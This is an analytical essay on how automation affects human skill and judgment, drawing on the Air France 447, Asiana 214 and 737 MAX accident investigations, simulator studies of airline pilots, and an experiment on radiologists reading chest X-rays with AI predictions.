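The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show the pilot where to point the nose, may have done more harm. The bars vanished when the airspeed readings failed and came back without anyone switching them on. When the continuous stall warning began, they were indicating a climb. The BEA thought the pilot had probably tried to follow them but could not be sure.

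The stall warning could also mislead. Below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings it depended on, so the warning stopped as the stall deepened. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice, he responded by pulling back, and the warning stopped. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that pulling back was working.

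In normal conditions the A330's computers prevent the pilot from stalling it. That protection had shut off when the speed data was lost. The BEA suggested that the co-pilot may not have understood this, and that he may have shared a common belief among pilots that the aircraft could not stall. If so, he would have had a reason to dismiss the stall warning, because the safeguard had always worked before.

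Cooperation between the two co-pilots also broke down. The captain had implicitly left the less experienced one in charge, although the other had more than five times as many hours on that type of aircraft. After the autopilot disconnected, leadership passed to the senior co-pilot without either of them saying so. Neither explained what he was trying to do, and on an A330 one pilot cannot easily see how the other is moving his control stick. At one point the senior co-pilot took control, and the junior immediately took it back without saying anything. Air France did not systematically train co-pilots to run a cockpit without a captain.

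The BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, or to handle unreliable speed readings there. They had practised stalls in a simulator at around 10,000 feet, where the margin before a stall is wider, and they had known the stall was coming. The BEA's final recommendations included eight on pilot training and simulators and five on displays and warnings. It recommended regular practice in recovering from high-altitude stalls, and simulator sessions that take pilots by surprise. It also recommended that regulators consider a dedicated message for this kind of fault and review when the flight director should reappear.

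### How far the report supports Mindell's reading

Autor and Manyika take their account of the crash from the 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves* by David Mindell, an engineer and historian at MIT. They conclude that the autopilot was a poor collaboration tool and that the pilots were out of practice.

The BEA's findings support the first conclusion if "autopilot" means the cockpit's automated systems as a whole. The crew had to take over suddenly, with a stream of messages but no diagnosis of the problem. But the investigators faulted the messages, the flight director and the stall warning, not the autopilot's disconnection. Airbus could have improved all three without changing how much of the flight the autopilot handled.

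The flight director complicates Autor and Manyika's argument. By their definition it is a collaboration tool, much like the head-up display they recommend, because it only advises and the pilot does the flying. If the BEA is right about its influence, it helped mislead the pilot, so keeping a person at the controls is not enough to protect them from bad guidance.

The BEA described a skill that the pilots' training had never given them. "Out of practice" is therefore less accurate, because it suggests a skill they once had and then lost. They also had little chance to acquire it in ordinary service, because airlines generally require the autopilot at cruising height, where aircraft may pass only 1,000 feet above one another. The co-pilot at the controls had flown 61 hours in the previous 30 days but had made only two take-offs and one landing, which is consistent with very little flying by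 hand. The investigators had no earlier measurement of his skill, so they could not show that it had declined. His situation was closer to that of Bainbridge's second generation of operators, who never ran the plant by hand.

Mindell also writes that the pilots were flying "a perfectly good airplane" as they fell, and could have recovered by lowering the nose and keeping the wings level. The engines and controls worked throughout, but the technique he describes is meant for unreliable speed readings, before a stall. The BEA thought that once the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute, only an exceptionally determined crew who understood the situation might have saved it.

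The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which Airbus A330s or A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in every case, and the stall warning sounded in nine. All 13 crews kept the aircraft within its limits, mostly by holding its attitude or descending. Because the same kind of handover usually ended safely, poor design alone cannot explain the crash.

Yet none of the 13 crews appears to have used the official procedure for unreliable speed. Many pilots in similar incidents were also surprised by the stall warning and doubted it. Airbus, Air France and the regulators had thought the risk was under control because a procedure existed. Pilots were not following the procedure, but nobody acted on this because the flights had ended safely.

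An incident on a TAM flight in 2003 shows that even a violent first reaction need not be fatal. Both pilots pulled back when the autopilot disconnected, one as far as the stick would go. When the stall warning sounded, they pushed the nose down hard, and the aircraft's height varied by less than 600 feet. When the Air France crew heard their stall warning, they pulled the nose up.

The investigators considered whether a different crew would have behaved the same way. The other incidents suggest that many crews would have been startled, neglected the procedure and doubted the first brief stall warnings, but nothing in those incidents suggests that many would have kept pulling back for so long. The crash therefore supports a modest version of Mindell's argument, that the cockpit and the training made a disaster more likely, though still not the expected result.

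### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, in clear weather. Three of the 307 people on board died. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the crash to a slow approach that the crew noticed too late (*Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall*, 2014).

The aircraft was too high as it neared the airport, so the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster. Because he had set a target altitude above the aircraft, it began to climb instead. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to keep a chosen speed, to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

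At 500 feet the aircraft was at exactly the right speed, 137 knots, but it was still slowing. The engines were idling and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. Asiana's rules required the crew to abandon the landing at that point. They recognised the danger at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, which was too late. According to NTSB slides, the speed had fallen to 110 knots by the time the instructor called it out, 90 feet above the ground. The board estimated that the pilot flying had not checked his speed for at least 24 seconds, and the instructor for at least 17, according to the trade publisher Informa Markets.

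The pilot flying was a trainee captain who had recently moved from an Airbus. He pulled the nose up to get back to the right path and expected the throttle to add power. It would have done so on the Airbus, or on the 777 if it had not been in HOLD. Robert Sumwalt, a board member and former airline pilot, thought the pilot had expected the aircraft to do something it was not designed to do, according to AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots. The pilot's training might have misled him. Sumwalt did not think the crew was incompetent.

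The system was hard to understand. The throttle would have gone back to controlling speed if both flight directors had been off at the same moment, but the 777's manuals did not mention this. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of turning both off on a visual approach and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. The instructor followed this habit only loosely, and the two switches were never off together.

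The NTSB named the crew's handling of the approach as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included the complexity of the automatic systems and the poor explanation of them in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training. It found that the pilots failed to monitor their speed partly because they relied on automation, but also because of fatigue, workload and their expectations.

Lack of practice also mattered. Asiana encouraged pilots to use all available automation and did not encourage them to fly by hand on passenger flights. The board judged that with more manual flying in training, the pilot would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. According to an account of the findings quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, this was his first visual approach in a real 777 without a glideslope, the radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway.

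Even so, lost skill was probably not the main problem. The pilots could read an airspeed display and push a lever forward, but they didn't do so in time because they believed the machine was controlling the speed. If that had been true, paying less attention to speed would have been fairly sensible. The models of misjudged advice and reduced effort assume that people know which part of the work the machine is doing, and the San Francisco crew did not.

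The NTSB wanted changes to both training and design. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), asked for better instruction on the throttle's modes, a special review of how the 777 controls speed, and low-speed alerts suited to landing. A second *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked Asiana to allow more manual flight in training and in service.

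### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, the pilots were flying by hand when software they had not switched on began pushing the plane's nose down.

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. When a sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If a pilot corrected the movement with the trim switches on the control column, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds later.

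Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 report on Lion Air 610 that the sensor in use was wrong by about 21 degrees because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain brought it back up more than 20 times. He then gave control to the first officer, who did not raise the nose enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Its engineers assumed that if the system misfired, pilots would recognise a "runaway stabiliser", a fault they already trained for, and cut electric power to the stabiliser with two switches. US guidance for certifying aircraft assumed that this would take about four seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator.

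The NTSB also reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots responded when the stabiliser moved by itself, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause the movement. In both accidents, the false sensor reading also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, along with alerts about speed and altitude. The pilots had to find the right procedure while several signs pointed to different faults.

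A crew could still counter MCAS without knowing it existed. Other pilots had done so the day before the Lion Air crash, in the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. With an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit, they cut the power to the stabiliser and continued to Jakarta.

After that crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to respond. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew did use the cut-off switches. But the engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying too fast for the crew to turn the wheel that moves the stabiliser by hand. Electric power then came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB, which had taken part in the inquiry, agreed that MCAS played a central role but objected that the investigators had paid too little attention to how the crew managed speed and thrust.

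These cases suggest that training is most likely to make up for poor design when instructors can explain the problem, pilots can recognize it as it happens, and they still have time to correct it. Asiana 214 comes closest to meeting these conditions, because an instructor can explain HOLD in a few minutes and a pilot who sees the speed falling needs only to add power.

It is harder to say what training Air France 447 calls for. The safe response was simple, and 13 other crews had managed without the procedure. But speed readings can fail in many ways, with different messages each time, and the BEA doubted that simulators could reproduce them all. Practice in holding the aircraft steady would help with any version of the fault, while practice in diagnosing it would help only if the next failure resembled the simulated one.

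Lion Air's pilots could not have trained specifically for MCAS, since nobody had told them it existed. The Ethiopian crew had written instructions, but these were not enough once the aircraft had gained speed. When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in 2020, it required both a new design and simulator training. MCAS now compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never so strongly that the pilot cannot counter it with the control column. With those changes, one bad sensor should no longer put an aircraft into a dive, even if the crew are slow to understand the problem.

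Airbus and Boeing had made a similar mistake before these accidents. Their safety cases relied partly on pilots responding promptly and correctly, but neither company had established that ordinary crews would do so. Airlines can train pilots to respond better, but a manufacturer that relies on their response still has to measure it in realistic conditions.

### What accident reports can and cannot show

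An investigation can show that a particular failure is possible and how it happens. It can also disprove an assumption, such as that pilots will always recognise a stall warning. It cannot show how common the failure is, because investigators begin with the flights that went wrong.

The same problem affects studies that pool many accidents. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), a report by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, cites an NTSB study that found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents, or 84%. Poor monitoring may well cause crashes, but the figure would not be evidence of that if observers found such errors on 84% of uneventful flights too. The BEA's 13 incidents are valuable because they include crews who faced the same fault and survived.

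After the Asiana findings, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution quoted Boeing as saying that airlines had used the automatic flight system for more than 200 million hours and 55 million safe landings. Those numbers make it very unlikely that the system was dangerous on most flights, but they do not measure how often pilots fell into the HOLD trap and noticed in time, or how many accidents would have happened with a clearer design.

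Hindsight makes the right action look more obvious than it was, because investigators know which of a dozen signals mattered, while the crew had to choose among them in seconds. Even good recordings leave gaps. The A330's recorder did not store everything shown on the right-hand display, where the co-pilot at the controls was looking, so the BEA had to calculate what he probably saw.

Investigators also cannot tell from a recording what would have happened otherwise. The NTSB's judgment that more manual flying would have helped the Asiana pilot is plausible, but nobody could test it on him. Investigators' choice of a main cause also depends partly on whom they expect to change. The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014) reported that, before the NTSB reached its findings, Asiana blamed both its pilots and the throttle's design, while Boeing blamed only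 the pilots. Both companies faced questions of liability. The BEA states that its investigations are not meant to assign blame, so it can list many factors without ranking them.

Accident investigations also leave out the crashes that automation prevented. The US DOT Office of Inspector General wrote that advances in automation had "significantly contributed to safety" in the same audit that warned that relying on automation might be weakening pilots' manual flying skills. The audit cites an FAA estimate that automation is in use for 90% of flight time.

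The audit does not estimate how many accidents automation has prevented, but Airbus's yearly accident statistics suggest a large effect. Airliners whose computers keep them within safe limits have had far fewer fatal losses of control per flight than the previous generation. Automation does not account for all of the improvement, because newer aircraft also have better engines and navigation and may fly for better-run airlines, but the official view is probably right.

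Comparisons between whole fleets can measure what accident reports miss. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* (2026), NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy described such evidence for cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that vehicles with both a collision warning and automatic emergency braking had half as many rear-end crashes as vehicles without them. It found no lower crash rate from partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches.

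That contrast fits Autor and Manyika's argument better than any of the air crashes does. Drivers still drive when they have warnings and emergency braking, while partial automation makes them supervisors. But the comparison does not isolate that difference, because the two kinds of system do different jobs and the people who buy or use them may drive differently.

### From autopilots to AI advisers

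These crashes are a limited guide to AI advisers because autopilots work differently. An autopilot flies the aircraft by fixed rules, whereas an AI that reads X-rays gives an opinion and leaves the decision to a doctor. The Air France autopilot disconnected with a loud warning when it could no longer work, but an AI adviser can give a wrong answer that looks just like its right ones, with nothing to alert the doctor to take over. A doctor who doubts the answer can usually take another look or ask a colleague, which a pilot 500 feet above the ground cannot do.

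The flight director and the stall warning resemble an AI adviser more than the autopilot does, because both only gave the Air France pilot information and left him to act. If the BEA's reconstruction is right, he gave too much weight to the flight director's incorrect guidance and too little to the correct stall warning. These mistakes would be automation bias and automation neglect, respectively, within the same minute. Telling him to trust automation more, or to trust it less, would have corrected one mistake but risked worsening the other, so he needed to know what each signal depended on.

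Asiana 214 resembles the use of AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. A user may believe that the system has checked a figure or run a test when it has not, and so may not do it themselves. MCAS more closely resembles software that acts without requesting approval and whose users do not know what it is allowed to do.

Boeing could have listed every mode of the 777's throttle, and after the accidents it could describe exactly when MCAS would act. Nobody can write such a list for a large AI model, because its behaviour comes from training on data rather than rules an engineer wrote. Users have to learn from experience where the model tends to go wrong, and this may change with a new version.

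## What simulators and flight records show about pilots' skills

Nobody had measured the Air France co-pilot's skill before the crash. In a simulator, researchers can give many pilots the same task, switch off one automatic system at a time and count the errors. Records of ordinary flights can show how often crews make similar errors and still land safely.

### Two tests of manual flying

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a NASA simulator of the Boeing 747-400, the aircraft they flew for a living. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, but only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director switched off. They flew into Memphis, an airport most of them did not know, with a co-pilot who worked for the researchers. He carried out orders but did not point out mistakes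 or suggest solutions.

The researchers tested hand control by having the pilots fly with the autopilot, by hand with the flight director, and by hand without the flight director. They counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or went so far off the landing path that the needle reached the end of its scale. The table shows how many assignments the pilots missed.

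| | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, without flight director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Arrival: altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Approach: speed | not tested | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Approach: glide slope | not tested | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Missed approach: speed | not tested | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |

During the arrival and the approach, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The pilots had more trouble with the missed approach, in which they break off the landing and climb away. (One sentence in the paper reverses the last row and attributes the extra speed errors to the flight director.) Casner and colleagues concluded that hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, though a little rusty.

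The pilots did much worse at keeping track of where they were. When the researchers took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and draws it on a map, 15 of the 16 could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it. But seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, three descended below the minimum safe altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Four never began a descent they had read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. The others went wrong when they failed to look at the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

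The researchers also introduced three faults, after secretly disabling the system that would have alerted the pilots to them. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 still followed it off their assigned altitude. When a heading indicator drifted, only nine diagnosed the fault. This was the hardest fault to diagnose, although Werfelman (2015) calls it the easiest in *Use It or Lose It*, a magazine summary of the experiment.

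The third fault resembled the one on Air France 447. The researchers blocked the airspeed sensors, so every speed display in the cockpit was wrong. All but one of the pilots worked out what had happened, yet all but one also slowed down until the stall warning went off. Fourteen lowered the nose when they first felt the warning, which the Air France co-pilot did not do, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots set off the warning no more than twice, and the others set it off between 4 and 13 times. Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better than the rest, perhaps because that training covered only a few familiar failures.

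About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they "set it and forget it". That is plausible, but with 16 people the true correlation could be from about 0.1 to 0.8, and a tired or easily distracted pilot might both lose focus and make more errors without having lost any skill.

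The experiment has no earlier measurement of these pilots' skills either, so it can't show what they had forgotten. The best evidence of forgetting that Casner and colleagues cite is a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to a set standard, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' manual control had barely declined, but they were significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight. US rules on recent experience follow a similar pattern. A pilot can fly alone in good visibility after almost two years away, but must have flown within the past six months to fly on instruments.

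Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) seems to contradict the finding about hand control. The researchers had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand without a flight director, following two needles that show how far the aircraft is from the radio beams leading to the runway. They compared short-haul with long-haul pilots, and captains with first officers. Long-haul pilots, who may make only a few flights a month, strayed farther from the beams than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy much better than total flying hours or time since flight school.

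The two results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted only deviations large enough to matter operationally. Haslbeck and Hoermann averaged how far each pilot strayed, so they could detect a loss of precision even in a pilot who never came close to that limit. The 747-400 is also mainly a long-haul aircraft, and hardly any of Casner's pilots practised without guidance. He and his colleagues were therefore testing whether pilots with little practice were still good enough. Such pilots can be good enough and still be worse than others, which is the comparison Haslbeck and Hoermann made.

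Sixteen pilots are also too few to show that a skill is safe. If one pilot in six were prone to drift off the glide slope, a sample of 16 would still include none of them about one time in twenty.

The larger study has a different weakness. Airlines do not assign pilots to long-haul fleets at random, so those pilots may differ from short-haul pilots in age, seniority or the aircraft they are used to. The study's subtitle also attributes the loss of skills to flight deck automation, but short-haul pilots use autopilots too. They get more practice largely because they take off and land more often. The comparison is therefore good evidence that practice matters but weaker evidence about automation, which is only one reason long-haul pilots get so little practice.

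### What the US working group found in flight records

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group brought together US regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots' unions and academics. Its *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) contains 29 findings and 18 recommendations. The group reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents from around the world that had happened since a similar US review in 1996 and had a final report by July 2009. That cut-off excluded Air France 447 and Asiana 214, so the group's figures are independent of those two cases.

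They chose events that involved the systems pilots use to control an aircraft's path and speed. They also used keywords to find voluntary reports from pilots and controllers, and studied 734 of them closely. For each event, they filled in a form listing the systems involved, the errors, and any design or training problems. They did not reinvestigate the events, so they counted a problem only if the original investigators had mentioned it.

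More than 60% of the accidents involved what the members called a manual handling error. The category covers clumsy recoveries from a stall, but also failing to watch the speed, mismanaging the automatic throttle, and not taking over because nobody had noticed that the autopilot was off. A well-practised pilot could make several of these errors, so the figure is not the share of accidents caused by lost flying skill. The members also chose accidents that involved control of the flight path, which makes such errors more likely to appear. They warn that their percentages do not show how common a problem is in all accidents.

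Other categories relate more directly to supervision. In over half of the accidents, the pilots were too removed from controlling the aircraft to be ready to take over. Pilots chose the wrong automatic mode in 27% of the accidents and trusted the automation too much in roughly a quarter.

The working group also had trained observers' records of 9,155 ordinary flights, a kind of data that most accident studies lack. The observers, who sat in the cockpit, noted equipment malfunctions on 20% of those flights, while investigators named a malfunction as a factor in only 15% of the accidents. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because observers note every fault and investigators only those that contributed to the accident, but they show that pilots routinely deal with failures. Only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had planned it and entered it in the computer. Nobody counts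 the accidents that crews prevent by handling faults and changes of plan, so a review that starts from accidents will underrate what people contribute.

The observers' data also support the worst result in Casner's table. When an approach was unstable, for instance because the aircraft was too fast or too high, crews broke it off only 3% of the time. When they did break it off, they exceeded a limit during the climb, such as the maximum speed for the flaps, in 98% of cases. Instructors told the working group that climbing away with all engines running was demanding, because an aircraft that is light and at high power reaches its new altitude within moments, while the crew are still retracting the flaps and wheels. Airline pilots seldom have to do this, and the simulator results and flight records suggest that they do it poorly.

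Crews could follow the procedures and still be confused about the automation. Many airlines have pilots call out each change of mode, but some crews did so correctly and still did not realize what the aircraft would do next. The crews who avoided trouble had thought through the consequences of a mode beforehand and talked about them. Several airlines told the working group that they had put too much emphasis on the callouts and too little on where the aircraft was going.

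Almost every organisation the working group interviewed raised the possibility that manual skills were declining, but few had direct evidence, because airlines do not usually collect data on those skills. The group cites a 1995 study by Veillette, which found that pilots of more and less automated aircraft handled the controls differently, particularly when something had gone wrong. This comparison addresses automation more directly than the one between short-haul and long-haul fleets, though the two groups of pilots may also differ in other ways.

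Concern then spread beyond the United States. Proposals in a working paper for ICAO (2019), the UN's aviation agency, included asking governments to identify and reduce "automation dependency" and developing recommendations to maintain manual skills. In a later study for ICAO, researchers looked for such dependency in accidents and major incidents. It is difficult to count because a flight recorder can show that a crew left the autopilot on, but not whether they doubted their own flying, were too busy to consider turning it off, or were following their airline's instructions. The US working group found that some airlines prefer automation because it is more precise and reduces pilots' workload.

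### The head-up display

If pilots lose their skills by supervising a machine, a display that leaves them flying the aircraft should be safer. For this reason, Autor and Manyika present the head-up display as a model for AI.

They name no source for their claim that it leads to fewer tail strikes and burst tyres than automatic landing does. The link after the claim goes to a 2024 Aviation Today article about how common the displays have become. A fair comparison would also be hard. According to the US working group, automatic landings are rare, happen only on certain runways, and exist mainly for very low visibility. Pilots normally prefer to land by hand. Simply counting tail strikes would therefore compare landings in different weather and at different airports, with few automatic landings to count.

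The best available evidence, from the FAA's *Advanced Cockpit Displays* (2022), a report required by Congress, instead compares flights with the display on and off, using recorded flight data. Crews had fewer unstable approaches and fewer warnings that they were too close to the ground when the display was on. This supports the claim that the display helps people fly, but the flights with it off were not all automatic landings, and pilots may switch it on in different conditions or be better trained at airlines that have bought it. For tail strikes and hard landings, the FAA relied on pilots' voluntary reports, which can explain how a display helped in a particular case but can't be used to calculate rates.

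Supporters of the display also cite two studies by the Flight Safety Foundation. In the first, from 1990, reviewers examined jet accidents from 1959 to 1989 and concluded that there would probably have been significantly fewer if each aircraft had carried a working display and a crew trained to use it. The second study covered 983 accidents over 13 years. Its reviewers judged that the technology could have prevented about a third of them or made them less severe, according to Phelps in *Flight Safety Foundation Study Finds Safety in HUDs*. Rockwell Collins, which makes the displays, paid for the second study.

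The method is a bigger problem than the funding. Reviewers who assume that the display works and that the crew uses it properly have ruled out most of the ways it could fail to help. They also cannot find accidents that the display would have caused, because most of the flights they review had no display. AVweb's *Can Head-Up Displays Prevent Accidents?* mentions a possible risk. American Airlines found that its Boeing 737 pilots tended to touch down farther along the runway than recommended when they used the display, though the airline had not yet drawn any conclusions.

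Autor and Manyika also claim that a pilot who flies with the display maintains and gains expertise. This is probably true of hand control. But the display combines direction, pitch, power and airspeed into one symbol, so the pilot no longer has to read several instruments and piece the picture together, which is the part of the work that pilots are most likely to forget. Casner and colleagues thought that flying by hand to a flight director's commands probably did not keep pilots' instrument scanning sharp, and the same may be true of a head-up display. The display also wouldn't give pilots practice in diagnosing a faulty instrument.

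### What regulators have asked for

In January 2013, the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have their pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. In its first recommendation, later that year, the working group said that pilots should get opportunities to practise manual flying and that training and tests should cover it directly. In 2016, the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA still had no adequate way to assess pilots' monitoring and manual flying, and could not tell how often airline pilots flew by hand. Without that information, the FAA could hardly judge whether its advice was working.

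The FAA responded most fully in November 2022, with an advisory circular called *Flightpath Management* (AC 120-123). It covers hand flying, the use of automation, monitoring, and control of the aircraft's speed and height together. That breadth fits the evidence better than a call for more hand flying alone would, because pilots in the simulator had more trouble thinking ahead than handling the controls. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency also makes recommendations in a bulletin on manual flying, which it revised in June 2025. Neither document is binding on airlines.

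None of the studies that regulators and researchers usually cite shows that more manual practice has reduced accidents. The simulator results suggest that practice probably improves flying, and the accident records suggest that better flying would probably save an aircraft sometimes. But accidents are now so rare that even a worthwhile effect would be almost impossible to detect. For example, if a group of airlines has two serious accidents a year, poor manual flying is decisive in a quarter of them, and extra practice prevents half of those, the expected number of accidents over ten years falls from 20 to 17.5. Chance alone can easily change such a total by four or five. Researchers would need more than four centuries of flying before the change, and about as many after it, to detect the improvement reliably.

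Other safety improvements would also make it hard to measure the effect of manual practice. The working group reports that the US fatality rate in commercial aviation had fallen by 83% by 2007, under a broad programme that began in the late 1990s. An airline that added manual practice during those years would have seen its safety record improve whether or not the practice helped.

Airlines could measure the effect on errors instead, because errors are far more common. Flight recorders already capture speed and altitude on every hand-flown approach and every climb away from the runway. An airline could give one group of crews extra practice before another and compare the two groups within months. It would also have to check whether pilots fly less precisely while practising on passenger flights. In Casner's simulator, pilots missed 23% of their assigned speeds on arrival when flying by hand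 with the flight director, against 8% with the autopilot. With 16 pilots, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

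## Experiments in which people receive AI advice

Casner and colleagues could test only 16 pilots. Researchers who study AI advice can recruit hundreds of people, because reading an X-ray or judging whether a patient is getting worse takes a few minutes at a computer. They can also randomly choose which cases come with a prediction, so they can be fairly confident that the prediction caused any difference in accuracy. But most of these experiments last a single session, so they can reveal misjudged advice and reduced effort but not deskilling.

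### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 patients in Stanford University's health system. For each condition, they used a slider to give the probability that the patient had it, then said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad conditions: airspace opacity, in which something other than air fills part of the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and the area around it.

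The AI was CheXpert, which was trained on 224,316 X-rays and estimated each probability from the image alone. Radiologists usually also have the patient's clinical history, which includes the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers showed radiologists X-rays by themselves, with the AI's predictions, with the clinical history, or with both.

Each radiologist read some cases with the AI and some without it, in one of three designs. Radiologists differ greatly in skill and are expensive to hire, so comparing a group that had the AI with a group that didn't would have required a very large budget.

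| | Radiologists | What each radiologist did | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | 159 | Read 60 patients once each, 15 in each of the four conditions | Nobody reads the same patient with and without the AI |
| Design 2 | 33 | Read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart | Radiologists might remember a patient or an earlier prediction |
| Design 3 | 35 | Read 50 patients without the AI, then the same 50 with it | A second reading might differ simply because it is the second |

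The radiologists in the second design worked for a Vietnamese hospital group, and most of the others worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The three designs gave similar results. In the second design, seeing a prediction in an earlier session had no visible effect on radiologists' later readings, so memory does not seem to have distorted the comparison. The participants were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally diagnosed the patients.

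The researchers compared the AI with the radiologists by AUC, the chance that a reader gives a higher probability of a condition to a patient who has it than to one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. It beat 89% of them at spotting a partly collapsed lung, but only 43% at spotting air trapped outside the lung.

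A formula that combined the AI's predictions with the radiologists' own ratings scored 0.88. The radiologists' ratings therefore contained information that the AI's predictions lacked, although the possible improvement over the AI alone was small.

When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own probabilities moved 18.3% closer to the AI's, but their average error did not fall. Agarwal and colleagues measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the correct answer, which was 1 if the condition was present and 0 if it was not. The average error was 0.226 when radiologists had neither the AI's predictions nor the patient's clinical history. Seeing the AI's predictions raised it by 0.003, with a margin of error ranging from about a 2% improvement to a 5% deterioration. Seeing the clinical history reduced it by 4%.

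### Where the AI helped and where it did harm

The average combines gains and losses. Radiologists who saw the AI's prediction became more accurate when it put the probability of a condition below 20%, but less accurate when it was in the middle of the range. The AI also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, and harmed those who would have been confident that the condition was absent. Autor and Manyika's word "declined" is accurate for the cases where the AI did harm, but not for the average.

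These losses imply that the radiologists misused the predictions. To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted their model's updating equation to the radiologists' answers. In the best-fitting version, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.26 and their own information a weight of 0.88, and they treated the two as independent. They therefore showed both automation neglect and signal dependence neglect.

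With these weights, AI evidence that should multiply the odds of disease by 4 multiplied them by only 1.4. A radiologist whose own reading gives an 80% probability of disease would therefore end up at about 83%. The correct answer is 94% if the AI's output reflects something the radiologist missed, and 80% if it reflects only the shadow the radiologist already saw. The radiologist loses most of the benefit of new evidence but overestimates the probability only slightly when the evidence is not new.

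Automation neglect alone cannot explain the losses, because the radiologists sometimes revised their estimates in the wrong direction. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, but they would have lowered them if they had taken into account that they and the AI were reading the same image.

Agarwal and colleagues also grouped the readings by the effect that double counting should have on them. The table shows the change in average error when radiologists saw the AI's prediction, so a negative number is an improvement.

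| Expected effect of counting the image twice | Share of readings | Observed change in error | Change for a perfect reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the estimate the right way, and not too far | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Moves it the right way, but perhaps too far | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Moves it the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The observed changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost exactly zero. A perfect reasoner would have cut the error by about 0.08, or roughly a third. Part of that gain would probably come from correcting the radiologists' over- or underconfidence rather than from the AI.

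The radiologists also seem more likely to have misjudged the AI's advice than to have put in less effort. They spent about 4% more time on each case when they saw the AI's predictions. The AI also affected radiologists who could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy in much the same way as those who couldn't. That bonus may have been too small to change their behaviour, so the evidence on time is more convincing.

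Another possible explanation is that fear of lawsuits makes radiologists willing to raise a probability but not to lower it. Agarwal and colleagues tested a rule in which radiologists always report the higher of their own estimate and the AI's, but it fitted the answers less well. The rule also cannot explain why the radiologists lowered their estimates, and became more accurate, when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

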